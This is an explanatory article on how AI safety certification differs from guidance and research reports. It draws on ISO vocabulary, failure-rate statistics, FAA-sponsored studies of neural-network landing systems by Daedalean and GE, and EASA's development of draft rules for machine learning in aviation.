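# Safety certification of AI systems, and how research reports differ from certification guidance

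## What a certificate, a guidance document and a research report each claim

Safety certification is a way to decide, before people depend on a product, whether it is safe enough for a stated use. An independent body assesses whether the evidence shows that the product meets written requirements, and issues the result in its own name. Aircraft, lifts and medical devices have been certified in some form for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to certify. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, learns its behaviour from examples, so an engineer cannot tell from the code what it will do with a new input. The maker may also replace it with a new version within weeks.

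Certification has also reached AI unevenly. An AI system inside an aircraft or a medical device comes under the rules authorities wrote for those products. Frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, mostly get evaluations instead, which test what a system can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. The evaluators publish their findings but don't approve the models. The documents from certification and evaluation look much alike, with similar charts and sometimes the same agency's logo, but their issuers commit themselves to different things. A reader who confuses them can mistake a good test result for permission to rely on a system.

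### Who attests to what

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its broadest term is conformity assessment, the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a need or expectation stated in, for example, a regulation or technical standard. The object assessed may be a product, process, person, organisation or claim.

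The definition does not specify who does the demonstrating. A first party makes or supplies the object. A second party has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no such interest. A consultant who carries out an internal audit on the maker's behalf still does first-party work, because the maker controls the audit. ISO calls it a declaration when a maker issues a formal statement that its product meets the requirements, and certification when a third party issues one. By these definitions, the common term "self-certification" is a contradiction.

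ISO lists regulators among its examples of second parties because they represent consumers and the public, but it has no term for a second party's formal statement. Aviation authorities nevertheless issue statements that everybody calls certificates. In this wider sense, which is more helpful for AI, certification is a formal statement by an independent body, public or private, that a defined object meets specified requirements for a stated scope and period.

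Authorisation is a public authority's legal permission to market or operate a product. The 2004 edition of the ISO vocabulary, which Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, still quotes, defined such permission as given for "stated purposes" or under "stated conditions". A system's intended use is the purpose, users and conditions for which someone assesses it, and the finding applies only to that use. An authority may ask to see a certificate before it authorises a product, but the certificate is not itself permission unless the law makes it so.

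An audit is an independent check of an organisation's claims, practices or systems against stated criteria. ISO adds, in a note to its definition, that the criteria must exist before the audit begins. Many audits produce a list of findings but no certificate.

Certifiers are themselves assessed through accreditation, a third party's formal statement that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. Accreditation bodies in turn review one another, and no higher body reviews their work. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation has headed this system, according to the International Accreditation Forum's (IAF's) *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). The new body, a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories,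 and its peer reviewers use the standard ISO/IEC 17011. Because accreditation concerns a certifier's general fitness for a kind of work, it gives a reader some reason to trust a certificate but doesn't show that the particular certificate is right.

Machine-learning papers also call a network "certified" when there is a mathematical proof that its output is stable under every change of the input within a stated bound, such as any shift of up to two per cent in the brightness of each pixel. The proof covers only that property. A body that certifies a product must also judge whether that property is the one that matters in use and whether the rest of the product meets its requirements, and it is accountable for that judgement.

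### From a legal requirement to a certificate

Legislators usually write safety requirements in general terms. Take a camera system that stops a warehouse vehicle when a person steps into its path. The law might demand only that the vehicle be safe for people nearby, which no laboratory can test as it stands. Somebody has to spell out how quickly the vehicle must stop, in what light, and how often it may fail. ISO (2025), in its draft guidelines for assessment schemes, advises scheme writers to express requirements as results or outcomes, with limiting values and tolerances. (The catalogue of ISO still listed the text, ISO/IEC 17067, as a final draft in June 2026.)

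Certification guidance is a document in which an authority states what evidence it would accept as showing that a product meets a requirement. A means of compliance is a method, often an industry standard, that the authority has accepted for meeting the requirement.

The maker and the certifier then carry out what ISO describes as a series of functions. They plan the assessment, choose samples, and test, inspect or audit. For a complicated system, the maker may combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A reviewer considers whether this work was suitable and sufficient, someone decides whether the object meets the requirements, and the certifier issues its statement. Surveillance may follow, in which some of the checks are repeated so that the statement stays valid.

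ISO calls the decision the "defining activity" of the whole process because test results apply only to the items tested, while a certificate can cover the entire object. For example, a laboratory that has tested twelve vehicles reports on those twelve, but the certifier vouches for the model, including all the units that were never tested. Most of the difference between a research report and a certificate is that the certifier has to generalize from the sample to the whole object and be able to defend doing so.

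Guidance is usually not binding, but it still carries weight. *Good guidance practices* (2019), the regulation under which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance, describes it as the agency's interpretation of, or policy on, a regulatory issue. A company may take another approach that satisfies the statutes and regulations, but FDA staff may depart from guidance "only with appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence".

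European aviation guidance binds authorities more tightly than FDA guidance does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopts means of compliance that are not law and cannot add to anyone's obligations. However, EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* explains that they carry a presumption of compliance, so an authority must treat a firm that follows them as complying with the law. An applicant can use FDA guidance to predict fairly well how officials will respond, but EASA's gives more assurance.

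A research report, meaning an account of a study's methods and findings, offers neither. Its science may be better than the science behind the guidance, but officials don't have to explain why they ignore it. The FDA's definition of guidance excludes agency reports, journal articles, speeches and press material, and the agency may not use them to announce new regulatory expectations to a broad audience for the first time. To turn a research finding on a complex scientific matter into an expectation, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments, review them and issue a final version. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) includes a notice in its research reports that they do not constitute certification policy.

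Research can still influence guidance and certification at several points. Before guidance exists, a study can show an authority which failures matter and which measurements are feasible. During an assessment, a report can serve as evidence. ISO anticipates that test results may predate the assessment, and it leaves each scheme to specify whether a certifier may use them and on what conditions. A careful certifier would want to know whether the researchers tested the same version for the same intended use, using a method the scheme recognises. After a certificate is issued, a published failure can give the certifier grounds to review the certification. Anyone may ask the FDA at any time to revise or withdraw its guidance, and a new study is an obvious reason to do so.

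The Certification Working Group, a group of experts convened by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute and two partner organisations, warns in *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) that most guidance frameworks for ethical AI are unsuited to conformity assessment and that people already misuse many of them for it. A guide's "requirements" may be much less thorough than those in a document written for assessment, so a firm could receive a certificate for meeting requirements that were never intended for certification.

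Side by side, the three kinds of document compare as follows.

| | Certificate | Guidance document | Research report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | An independent body, public or private | An authority, often after public comment | Researchers, whoever employs them |
| Question answered | Does this object meet these requirements? | What evidence would the authority accept? | What did the researchers try, and what did they find? |
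| Object covered | The whole object within the stated scope, including units that nobody tested | A class of products or applications | The items, versions and conditions in the study |
| Standard of proof | Enough evidence for the certifier to decide that the object meets the scheme's requirements | No proof about any one product; the authority gives its reading of the rules | The norms of the field, such as a stated method and a measure of uncertainty |
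| Period of validity | Until expiry, suspension or withdrawal, often with surveillance | Until the authority revises or withdraws it | No set period; the finding remains a fact about what the researchers tested |
| Effect of a change to the system | The scheme should set how large a change calls for a new assessment | None, unless the change takes the system outside the guidance | The result may no longer apply, and nobody has a duty to check |
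| Who answers for an error | The certifier for its decision, the maker for the product; legal liability depends on contract and national law | The authority, which can correct the text; the applicant must still satisfy the law | The authors, by correction or retraction |

The last row offers less assurance than many buyers assume. ISO notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee. The certifier states only that conformity has been adequately demonstrated. A complaint goes first to the certifier and, if that fails, can go to the scheme's owner. A certificate also does not always rest on stronger evidence than a research report. If the requirements are lax, a product can meet all of them and still be worse than one that a demanding study has faulted.

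### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose researchers test the warehouse system 300 times by moving a dummy into the vehicle's path, and the vehicle stops every time. Assume that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance p of failure. The chance of passing one trial is then 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

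(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

which for 300 trials is 3/300, or 1%. The exact solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/300), is 0.99%. Statisticians know the shortcut as the rule of three.

The 95% means that, whatever the true failure rate, this method sets the bound too low at most one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this system fails less than 1% of the time. Calculating that probability would require assuming how likely each failure rate was before the test. A run without failures also doesn't show that the system never fails. A system that fails once in 500 attempts has about a 55% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

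The researchers can now report that this version failed in none of 300 independent trials under the conditions they describe, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate under those conditions at about 1%. This finding is complete and honest without a judgment on whether 1% is good enough, as long as they also disclose any earlier runs that went badly.

A certifier has to judge whether a system's failure rate is low enough to be safe. If a vehicle meets a person 200 times a day, a 1% failure rate means two failures a day, and few people would call that safe. Supporting a limit of one failure in 1,000 at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of one in a million would take about three million. Testing alone soon becomes impractical for rare and serious failures, so certifiers also have to examine how the maker designed and built the system.

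The trials must also represent real use. If every dummy stood upright in a bright vest, the bound doesn't apply to a worker crouching in a dim aisle. Repeating scenes can also make the bound misleading. Suppose the researchers staged 30 scenes and ran each one ten times. If the system always gives the same result in the same scene, they have only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%. The certifier can't see this from the arithmetic and has to examine how the researchers chose the scenes.

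The 300 trials tested only one version of the software, and an update may raise or lower the failure rate. The Certification Working Group lists gradual change through successive versions among the features of AI that can evade established certification, and asks whether anyone can reproduce a past version of a model. ISO's draft guidelines leave each scheme to set how far an object may change before it needs a new assessment. For the warehouse system, a scheme could certify one frozen version or list the changes that the maker may make without a new assessment.

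Finally, suppose that a year later a vehicle fails to stop for a real person. The researchers' report is still correct, since the 300 clean trials happened and a 1% bound on the failure rate does not rule out failures. The researchers have no duty to act, but the certifier has to find out whether the system has stopped meeting its requirements or whether this was one of the failures that the agreed rate allows for. ISO lists measures for a scheme to settle in advance, including root-cause analysis, a deadline for correction, suspension or withdrawal of the certificate, and a product recall.

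## Two FAA research reports on neural networks for landing

The FAA has sponsored two detailed studies of neural networks that help an aircraft land. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes a camera system that the Swiss company Daedalean built and flew. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince et al., 2026), written by employees of GE's aerospace and energy businesses, develops a safety argument for a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. Both reports have the FAA's name on the cover and open with the same notice, which includes the sentence "This document does not constitute FAA policy."

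According to the notice, the US Department of Transportation distributes the reports "in the interest of information exchange", so publication shows only that the government thought the work worth sharing. The government also assumes no liability for the contents or their use, so a manufacturer that copies a design from one of the reports should not expect the government to share the blame if the design proves unsafe.

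The government does not endorse products or manufacturers, and trade names appear only where they are essential to a report. This matters most for Daedalean, which was working with avionics makers to bring neural-network products to market. Two FAA staff flew aboard its test aircraft, and marketing material could have presented that as an endorsement. The findings are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent the views of the agency that funded them, so it is wrong to cite either study as "the FAA found." Daedalean assessed its own product using a process it had helped to invent, which makes its work first-party in ISO's terms.

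Because of the sentence about policy, a company can't tell a certification office that the FAA has already accepted the method in a report, and an official can't cite the report to demand that the company use it. Finally, the notice directs anyone who wants to use a report to the FAA organisation that sponsored it. Somebody reading a 2021 study five years later can't tell from the text whether the agency has since adopted its ideas or dropped them.

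The FAA still pays attention to the research. It put the report by Balduzzi and colleagues on its website in May 2022, according to the company announcement carried by AVweb (2022). The report's goals include informing future policy, and Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* reported that the work was expected to help shape certification requirements. Those requirements don't exist yet, so companies can't comply with them.

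### Daedalean's landing camera

Daedalean's Visual Landing System gives the pilot of a light aircraft the kind of guidance that radio landing aids provide at better-equipped airports. Its only external sensor is a forward-facing camera. The company designed it for daylight and clear weather, from about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) before the runway to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 m). The study does not evaluate guidance from there through touchdown.

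The camera takes six pictures a second. One neural network searches each picture for runways, and ordinary software tracks the one selected for landing from frame to frame. A second network receives a small image cropped around that runway and produces six numbers that describe the runway's outline, along with an estimate of their uncertainty. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position and attitude from the outline. The calculation uses the runway's true width from a database, because a single camera can't distinguish a small runway nearby from a large one far away. A final step smooths the results over time.

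Dividing the work this way makes the system easier to check. The display draws the outline over the camera picture. If the lines match the runway's edges and the database has the right runway width, the calculated position will also be right, regardless of how the network produced the outline.

Daedalean developed the second network using what it calls the W-shaped process, which it had drawn up with EASA in two earlier projects. Engineers develop conventional aviation systems in a V-shaped process. They work down one side from aircraft requirements to detailed ones, build the software at the bottom, and work up the other side, checking each level against its requirements. This works less well for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from data and nobody can identify a requirement by inspecting its millions of parameters. The W-shaped process keeps the outer arms of the V and adds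 steps between them.

The team first defines the conditions in which the network must work and collects data that represent them. It splits the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set that the developers may not use. Before training, it sets the performance measures and their targets. It then trains models until one meets the targets and checks that model on the test set, at the middle peak of the W. On the second downward stroke, engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which may change its behaviour, so they must check it again there. Finally, someone independently verifies that the data matched the requirements and that the test set was not used in training.

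The purpose of these steps is to make a result from statistical learning theory hold in practice. Write E_in for the model's average error on its training data and E_out for its expected error over all the inputs it could receive in service. Under suitable conditions,

P(E_out < E_in + ε) > 1 − δ

With probability greater than 1 − δ, the average error in service exceeds the average error in training by less than a margin ε. The margin shrinks as the amount of training data grows. But the result assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the conditions of actual use, and it limits only the average error. A model with a small average error can still make rare, very large errors, which are the kind that cause accidents.

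### DO-178C and the assurance levels

Balduzzi and colleagues also compared the W-shaped process with DO-178C, the standard that developers of airborne software normally follow. DO-178C sets objectives for how a team plans, writes, reviews and tests its software. A reviewer should be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

The comparison covers ten groups of objectives. Four of them, including quality assurance and contact with the certification authority, needed no additional evidence for a neural network, but the other six did. During planning, for example, the team would also write a plan for the learning aspects of certification. Developers would add an analysis of the network's performance to the conventional analysis of source code. Reviewers would ask how well the test data cover the operating conditions, as well as how much of the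 code the tests have exercised.

The translation is reasonable, but it was Daedalean's own. One of the project's aims was to verify that the process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's rules. The report concludes that the process can produce the necessary evidence, but the FAA's publication of the report does not mean that the agency has accepted the process as a means of compliance.

How much evidence a developer needs depends on the development assurance level, or DAL. Safety engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft and the people in it if a function failed, and the worst plausible effect sets the level. The hazard analysis in the Daedalean study supplies an example for each level from A to D. (Level E is for functions whose failure has no effect on safety.)

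| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example from Daedalean's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Wrong guidance that goes undetected, on an aircraft with no pilot |
| B | Hazardous | Loss of guidance that goes undetected, on an aircraft with no pilot |
| C | Major | Wrong guidance to a pilot, without a warning |
| D | Minor | Loss of guidance to a pilot, who then lands by eye |

The same camera and networks appear in every row. When a pilot is looking at the runway in daylight, wrong guidance is a serious problem, but the pilot can notice and correct it. With no pilot and no independent check, it could cause the aircraft to hit the ground. Daedalean therefore assigned the guidance function level C as an aid to pilots and level A for autonomous landing, though it included the autonomous case only as an example. A finding that the system is good enough to aid pilots does not support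 using it for autonomous landing.

### Two flights in Florida

On 31 March 2021 Daedalean demonstrated a prototype on a Cessna 182 in Florida. The report lists two flights and eighteen approaches, not counting the final landing of each flight. Daedalean had trained the networks on images of some of the runways but had never shown them the others.

The first flight took place around midday in good weather. On the first approach, to a runway the company had trained on, the system locked on at about 1.9 nautical miles and for most of the descent stayed within 0.3 degrees of the path measured by GPS. On two of the next three approaches, the pilot deliberately turned sharply, and the system lost track of the runway for a few seconds. According to the report, this happened because the prototype's computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds.

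The aircraft then made four approaches to an unfamiliar runway at Vero Beach. Two went well. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system never converged on the correct one. Its estimates were so uncertain that it gave no guidance, which is much safer than guiding the aircraft to the wrong place. Between airports, it also briefly tracked a river with two bridges, mistaking the bridges for the ends of a runway.

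The second flight began shortly before sunset, with the sun in the camera's view. The system worked on three approaches to another unfamiliar runway, although it slightly underestimated the distance and height because the database listed a slightly wrong runway width. On seven approaches to a runway with very little training data, it locked on later and later as the light faded, but always more than a nautical mile away. The FAA's pilots remarked that in the evening it failed to detect a runway they could see. It did not engage at the final landing. By then it was too dark for the conditions Daedalean had specified, so this did not breach the system's requirements, but a pilot would need to know about it.

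According to the report, the system "performed well and failure cases were well understood". AVweb summarized the flights as showing robust performance on trained and untrained runways, but did not mention the two approaches without guidance.

### What Daedalean left undone

The project skipped the step that the W-shaped process depends on most. Daedalean never collected a test set, citing the cost and the system's unfinished design, and used validation data instead. Developers choose between models based on their validation results, so a good result on that data is partly due to the selection.

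In one interim check on validation data, the typical error in locating the near end of the runway was 1.6 pixels on held-out images from familiar landings and 17.3 pixels on runways excluded from training. The network also greatly underestimated its uncertainty on the excluded runways, where its errors were larger. About 68% of errors should fall within one standard deviation of the estimate, but only 27% did for this measurement. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the model had memorised some features of the runways it trained on and needed more work.

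Daedalean's staff had labelled more than 200,000 real images, but these came from 14 airports, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. The number of airports matters more than the number of frames for judging whether the system will work at a new airport. The researchers also divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells and found data in about 700. Many of the empty cells represented situations too dangerous to fly just to take photographs, such as pointing well away from the runway when very close to it.

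For the flights, the company switched off the component that detects unfamiliar images because it was unfinished. The prototype's hardware and software were not meant to meet the aviation standards either. The report describes the project as "not a full certification exercise", which was a sensible limit for a first project of this kind. Someone deciding whether to grant a certificate would still have to ask for everything the project left out.

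### GE's three properties

GE's researchers asked what any process would have to establish, whereas Daedalean tried to extend an existing one. They used the Overarching Properties, a framework that the FAA and NASA are considering as the basis for an alternative means of compliance for software that the usual standards don't suit. A 2023 GE report for the FAA set out a first version of the arguments, which the team tried on a level D application with minor failure consequences and fairly simple operating conditions. Paul and colleagues wanted a harder case for the 2026 report.

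The researchers scored four candidate systems. Publishability, commercial interest to the FAA and the complexity of the AI had the highest weight, 9. Safety criticality had a weight of 1, and the maturity of the existing verification evidence had a weight of 0. These criteria suit a research project but would be an odd way to choose which system to certify. The winning system uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Nobody had assigned it a level through a real certification project. The researchers assumed level A "for the purpose of research", because a failure could be catastrophic and that level would test their arguments most severely.

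The network came from earlier work by other researchers. They collected images in a flight simulator, from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B at a single runway in Washington State. They cropped each image and reduced it to an 8 by 16 grid of grey values to keep the network simple enough for mathematical analysis. The network uses those 128 values to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing.

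The team that made the data trained one model for each of four conditions and a fifth on all of them together, using 179,327 images for training and 26,396 for testing. The fifth model's loss was 2.7 under overcast skies, 3.2 in the morning and 3.7 in the afternoon. At night it was 15.7, four to six times as high. That was still lower than the night losses of the model trained only on night images (21.6) and the three daytime models (69 to 103).

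These losses combine squared errors in distance and in angle, so a pilot cannot tell from them how many metres off the centre line the aircraft might be, or how often it would leave the runway. Paul and colleagues reasonably take the all-conditions result as a sign that the model can generalise across lighting conditions, but they used only one runway, and it was simulated. The design includes cameras on the nose and both wings, but all the images came from the right wing.

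The three properties are what the argument has to establish about the finished component.

Intent means that the behaviour the engineers have written down is what the people who need the system want from it. The report's example requirements, which are only illustrations, require the system to compute the angle between the aircraft and the centre line but not the sideways distance, which the steering also needs. In a real project, a reviewer checking for intent would have to catch this omission, because a network could meet every written requirement and still be useless.

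Correctness means that the component does what the requirements state under foreseeable operating conditions. For a neural network, much of the evidence comes from tests on data that the developers never handled. The authors want development and qualification to be kept separate and to use separate data, so that developers can't tune the network to pass the qualification tests.

Innocuity requires that any part of the component not called for by the requirements have "no unacceptable impact". In conventional software, a reviewer can often find a function that no requirement explains and have it removed or shown to be harmless. A network's parameters act together, so no one can match a group of them to a particular requirement. Reviewers therefore cannot isolate the unrequired parts for inspection, although the network may well have behaviour that no requirement calls for.

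Paul and colleagues therefore argue from failures. If the engineers have identified every way the component could contribute to unacceptable harm, and have dealt with each one through a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output, then no part of the component can cause unacceptable harm. Any part that could would already have been identified and dealt with.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion holds only if the argument covers every failure condition. The authors list six, two each for the whole system, the camera subsystem and the network. The two for the network are mistakes caused by ordinary image distortions, and unfamiliar images that leave the system without an output. The authors say that other failure conditions exist, but that specifying them was outside the project's scope. In a footnote, they concede that it is hard to prove mathematically that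 any such list is complete for a real-world system. They show what an argument for innocuity would look like, but do not establish, or claim to establish, that this system is innocuous.

A network can also cause harm without malfunctioning. Even a well-trained one will sometimes give a wrong answer for a normal image it was not trained on. The report counts any such behaviour as a failure condition if it could cause a problem at a higher level of the system. The network can't detect the mistake, so other equipment must. For this reason, the design has three cameras and three networks, and the flight management system, which turns their estimates into steering commands, must report a failure when all three disagree for ten cycles in a row.

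### From eighteen approaches to a billion hours

For a large passenger aircraft, the usual target is no more than about one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. (Rules for light aircraft such as Daedalean's Cessna can be less strict.) A level A function has to fit within that target, and flight tests alone fall far short of showing that it does.

Even if all eighteen of Daedalean's approaches had been flawless, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 15% per approach (the rule of three, which is less accurate for so few trials, gives 17%). A system that fails on one landing in seven would still have about a 6% chance of producing the same clean record.

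The system gave no guidance on two of the eighteen real approaches. If those count as failures, the bound rises to about 31%. The system also briefly lost the runway on two others, and counting those as well raises the bound to about 44%. Whether they should count depends on the requirements, which a certifier should settle before looking at the results. All these figures assume independent trials, but Daedalean made the eighteen approaches in a single day, to four runways.

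Now take the target. A bound of one in a billion per hour requires

n ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

without a single catastrophic failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years. The software would also have to stay the same throughout. An approach of the kind Daedalean recorded lasts about 90 seconds, so its eighteen approaches amount to less than half an hour of landing guidance. Engineers can restate the target per landing for a function that works only then, but this hardly helps. If the average flight lasts two hours, one failure in a billion hours becomes two in a billion landings, and showing that would take 1.5 billion landings.

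A simulator can run landings much faster than an aircraft can fly them, so the number of trials is no longer the obstacle. But the bound would hold only for the simulated world. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that synthetic images are not strictly part of the system's real operating conditions, however realistic they look to a person. For example, if the simulator never produces two bridges that resemble a runway, even a billion runs will not show how the network responds to them.

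Aviation deals with this by relying on design assurance as well as testing. Conventional software does not wear out. A mistake is in every copy from the first day and causes trouble when the right circumstances arise, so the best time to find it is while people are writing and reviewing the code. Level A requires the most thorough design assurance, with more of the checks done independently. No one measures whether the resulting software fails less than once in a billion hours. The authority judges that this much care is enough, based partly on long experience with code that people wrote and could read.

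One can object that a careful process does not guarantee a safe product. This objection is stronger for neural networks, because there is little experience to support the judgement that a careful process is enough. A network also resembles a sensor that is wrong some fraction of the time, so engineers would like a failure rate for their calculations. Paul and colleagues list how to obtain one as an open question. Daedalean's network gave an uncertainty with each estimate, but on unfamiliar runways those uncertainties were much too small to use in a safety calculation.

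Redundancy can bring the numbers back within reach. Suppose that each of three camera channels fails on one landing in 1,000. About 3,000 landings without a failure would support that claim, which is a feasible test programme. If the channels fail independently, the chance that all three fail on the same landing is

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

or one in a billion. But suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects every channel, such as glare or a gap in the training data they share. All three then fail together about once in 100,000 landings, ten thousand times as often. No practical number of landings would prove that the channels are independent to the degree required, so engineers have to argue it from the design.

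It is hard to argue that three copies of one network will fail independently. If all three misread a wet runway in the same way, they will agree, so GE's requirement to report disagreements will not expose the error. Daedalean faced a similar problem on a smaller scale. It ran four versions of its second network and used their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, but the four had the same architecture and similar training and differed only in their random starting values. Balduzzi and colleagues caution that anyone who relies on such a group must justify the claim that its members do not fail in the same ways.

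The hazard analysis for autonomous landing requires an independent monitor that checks the guidance against data from other sensors. Satellite navigation is one candidate, since neither glare on the camera nor jamming of the satellite signal would affect both systems. A manufacturer that combined the two could accept a much higher failure rate in each, so it could test each in a realistic number of flights. It would still have to show that nothing makes both fail at once. A wrong entry in the runway database, like the one that caused errors in the distance estimates in Florida, might do so if both systems relied on it.

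## How European aviation research became draft certification guidance

Daedalean's work with the European agency EASA had more effect on rules than its work with the FAA. EASA and Daedalean ran two joint research projects on neural networks in aircraft between 2019 and 2021. EASA used the results in a series of concept papers, which tell applicants what evidence to prepare, and in November 2025 it proposed rule material on AI in aviation. All these documents include the requirement that training and test data represent the conditions in which the network will operate.

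### Two reports with a disclaimer

EASA planned this progression from the start. Its first AI roadmap, published in February 2020, set out three phases: writing guidelines, using them to develop regulations and acceptable means of compliance, and later adapting the results to fully autonomous operations. The first project with Daedalean, known as CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks), was part of the first phase. It ran for ten months, used a visual landing aid as its example, and produced a 135-page report that introduced the W-shaped process. EASA and Daedalean published 104 of those pages in March 2020.

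The second project lasted from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a camera system that detects other aircraft. The first project had mostly considered a network in the abstract. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how the second examined ways to move a trained network to an aircraft's computer without losing the performance engineers had measured, what explanations of the network's output people need, and how its errors affect the safety of the whole aircraft.

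Under the disclaimer, the report is not binding advice, and nobody may take its contents as creating "any expectations with respect to any future certification or approval whatsoever". In its own notice, the FAA says only that a report is not policy. EASA had good reason to go further, because six of its employees are among the authors and it might later have to decide on Daedalean's products. Daedalean, which EASA regulates, also holds the copyright, although EASA's name is on the cover.

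The arrangement gave EASA access to engineers who were building a real product. It also let a future applicant help shape the ideas the agency would use to judge it. Those ideas have some outside support, since Cima and colleagues report that the separate DEEL certification workgroup published compatible findings a year after the first report. Still, a method that suits one company's camera systems may not suit other companies' products, and other firms had no formal chance to object until EASA began consulting on guidance.

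### Why the data must match the conditions

Cima and colleagues call a match between the data a network receives and the conditions its developers planned for "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data". A simple calculation shows why. Let w be the share of landings that take place in a given condition and e the network's failure rate in that condition. The overall failure rate is the sum over all conditions:

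E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Suppose a network fails on 0.1% of landings in full daylight and 4% at dusk. If 5% of the test landings take place at dusk, the measured failure rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% ≈ 0.3%

An airline then buys the system for a winter schedule on which 40% of landings are at dusk. The rate becomes

0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 4% ≈ 1.7%

The network is the same and the test was conducted honestly, but the failure rate is more than five times as high because the test data did not represent the airline's conditions.

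Data are representative if they contain each condition in about the proportion that occurs in service, and complete if they contain every condition at least somewhere. If the test has no landings in haze, e is unknown for haze, and the overall rate could be anything up to the share of landings made in haze. The two aims can conflict, because engineers often collect extra examples of rare, dangerous conditions to make the data complete, and the data then no longer match the proportions of normal service. Engineers can correct for this by measuring the failure rate separately in each condition and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs in service.

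Daedalean divided aircraft positions into 1,000 cells, about 300 of which were empty. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% in every cell would require 300 independent trials without a failure in each, or 300,000 in total. The company's labelled images, many of them near-duplicates, fall far short of that. With 100 larger cells, 30,000 trials would be enough, but each cell would then average over conditions that might matter separately. Someone has to choose the cell size, because the statistics alone do not determine it.

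### Objectives for applicants

In April 2021 EASA opened a consultation on its "first usable guidance" for machine learning, which covered only systems that assist people. EASA said the guidance was meant to guide applicants and to anticipate later guidance and requirements. The agency wrote it while the second Daedalean project was still under way, and each influenced the other. For example, the 2020 report used the name "data verification" for the independent check of the data in the W-shaped process. EASA renamed it "independent data and learning verification", and the second joint report adopted the new name.

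EASA classifies AI into levels by how much a person remains involved. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. The definitions below come from a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

| EASA's AI level | Role of the system | First concept paper to cover it | In the November 2025 proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports a person in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | April 2021 | Yes |
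| 2 | Works with a person and takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight | Issue 02, March 2024 | Yes |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Proposed Issue 03, June 2026 | No |

(There is also a Level 0, for automated analysis that has no direct user and no link to a decision.)

Besides adding Level 2, EASA used Issue 02 to develop its guidance on learning assurance, explaining a system's output and assessing ethical questions, and to introduce guidance on how people and AI work as a team. An applicant therefore needed evidence about the cockpit and crew as well as the network. In its conference paper, EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system's output too much or too little.

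The concept paper uses the operational design domain (ODD) as the standard for representative data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the ODD captures the operating conditions for the part of the system that contains the machine-learning model. For a landing camera, these might include distance from the runway, height of the sun, visibility and type of runway surface. Several EASA objectives, including DM-08 and LM-16, require the applicant to show that the data represent the ODD and that verification covers every dimension of it, with no gap that affects safety.

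Unlike Cima and colleagues' factual statement about neural networks, EASA's objective requires the applicant to act. A company with Daedalean's 300 empty cells would have to fill them, restrict the system to a smaller domain, or argue that the missing positions don't matter.

However, EASA leaves the choice of tools and processes to the applicant, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out. This is sensible, because a method for camera images may be useless for engine data, but two applicants can then read the same objective and produce very different amounts of evidence. EASA turned to research again for help with its two-year Machine Learning Application Approval project, MLEAP, which tested tools and methods for checking whether data are complete and representative and for handling rare cases. EASA describes the result as a selection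 grid, from which a developer can choose a suitable method.

### Proposed rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, along with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. The specifications address the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the requirement that training and test data be sufficiently representative.

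If EASA adopts the package, a company that follows the means of compliance will be presumed compliant, a benefit that a concept paper does not give. Until adoption, the company can use the text only for planning.

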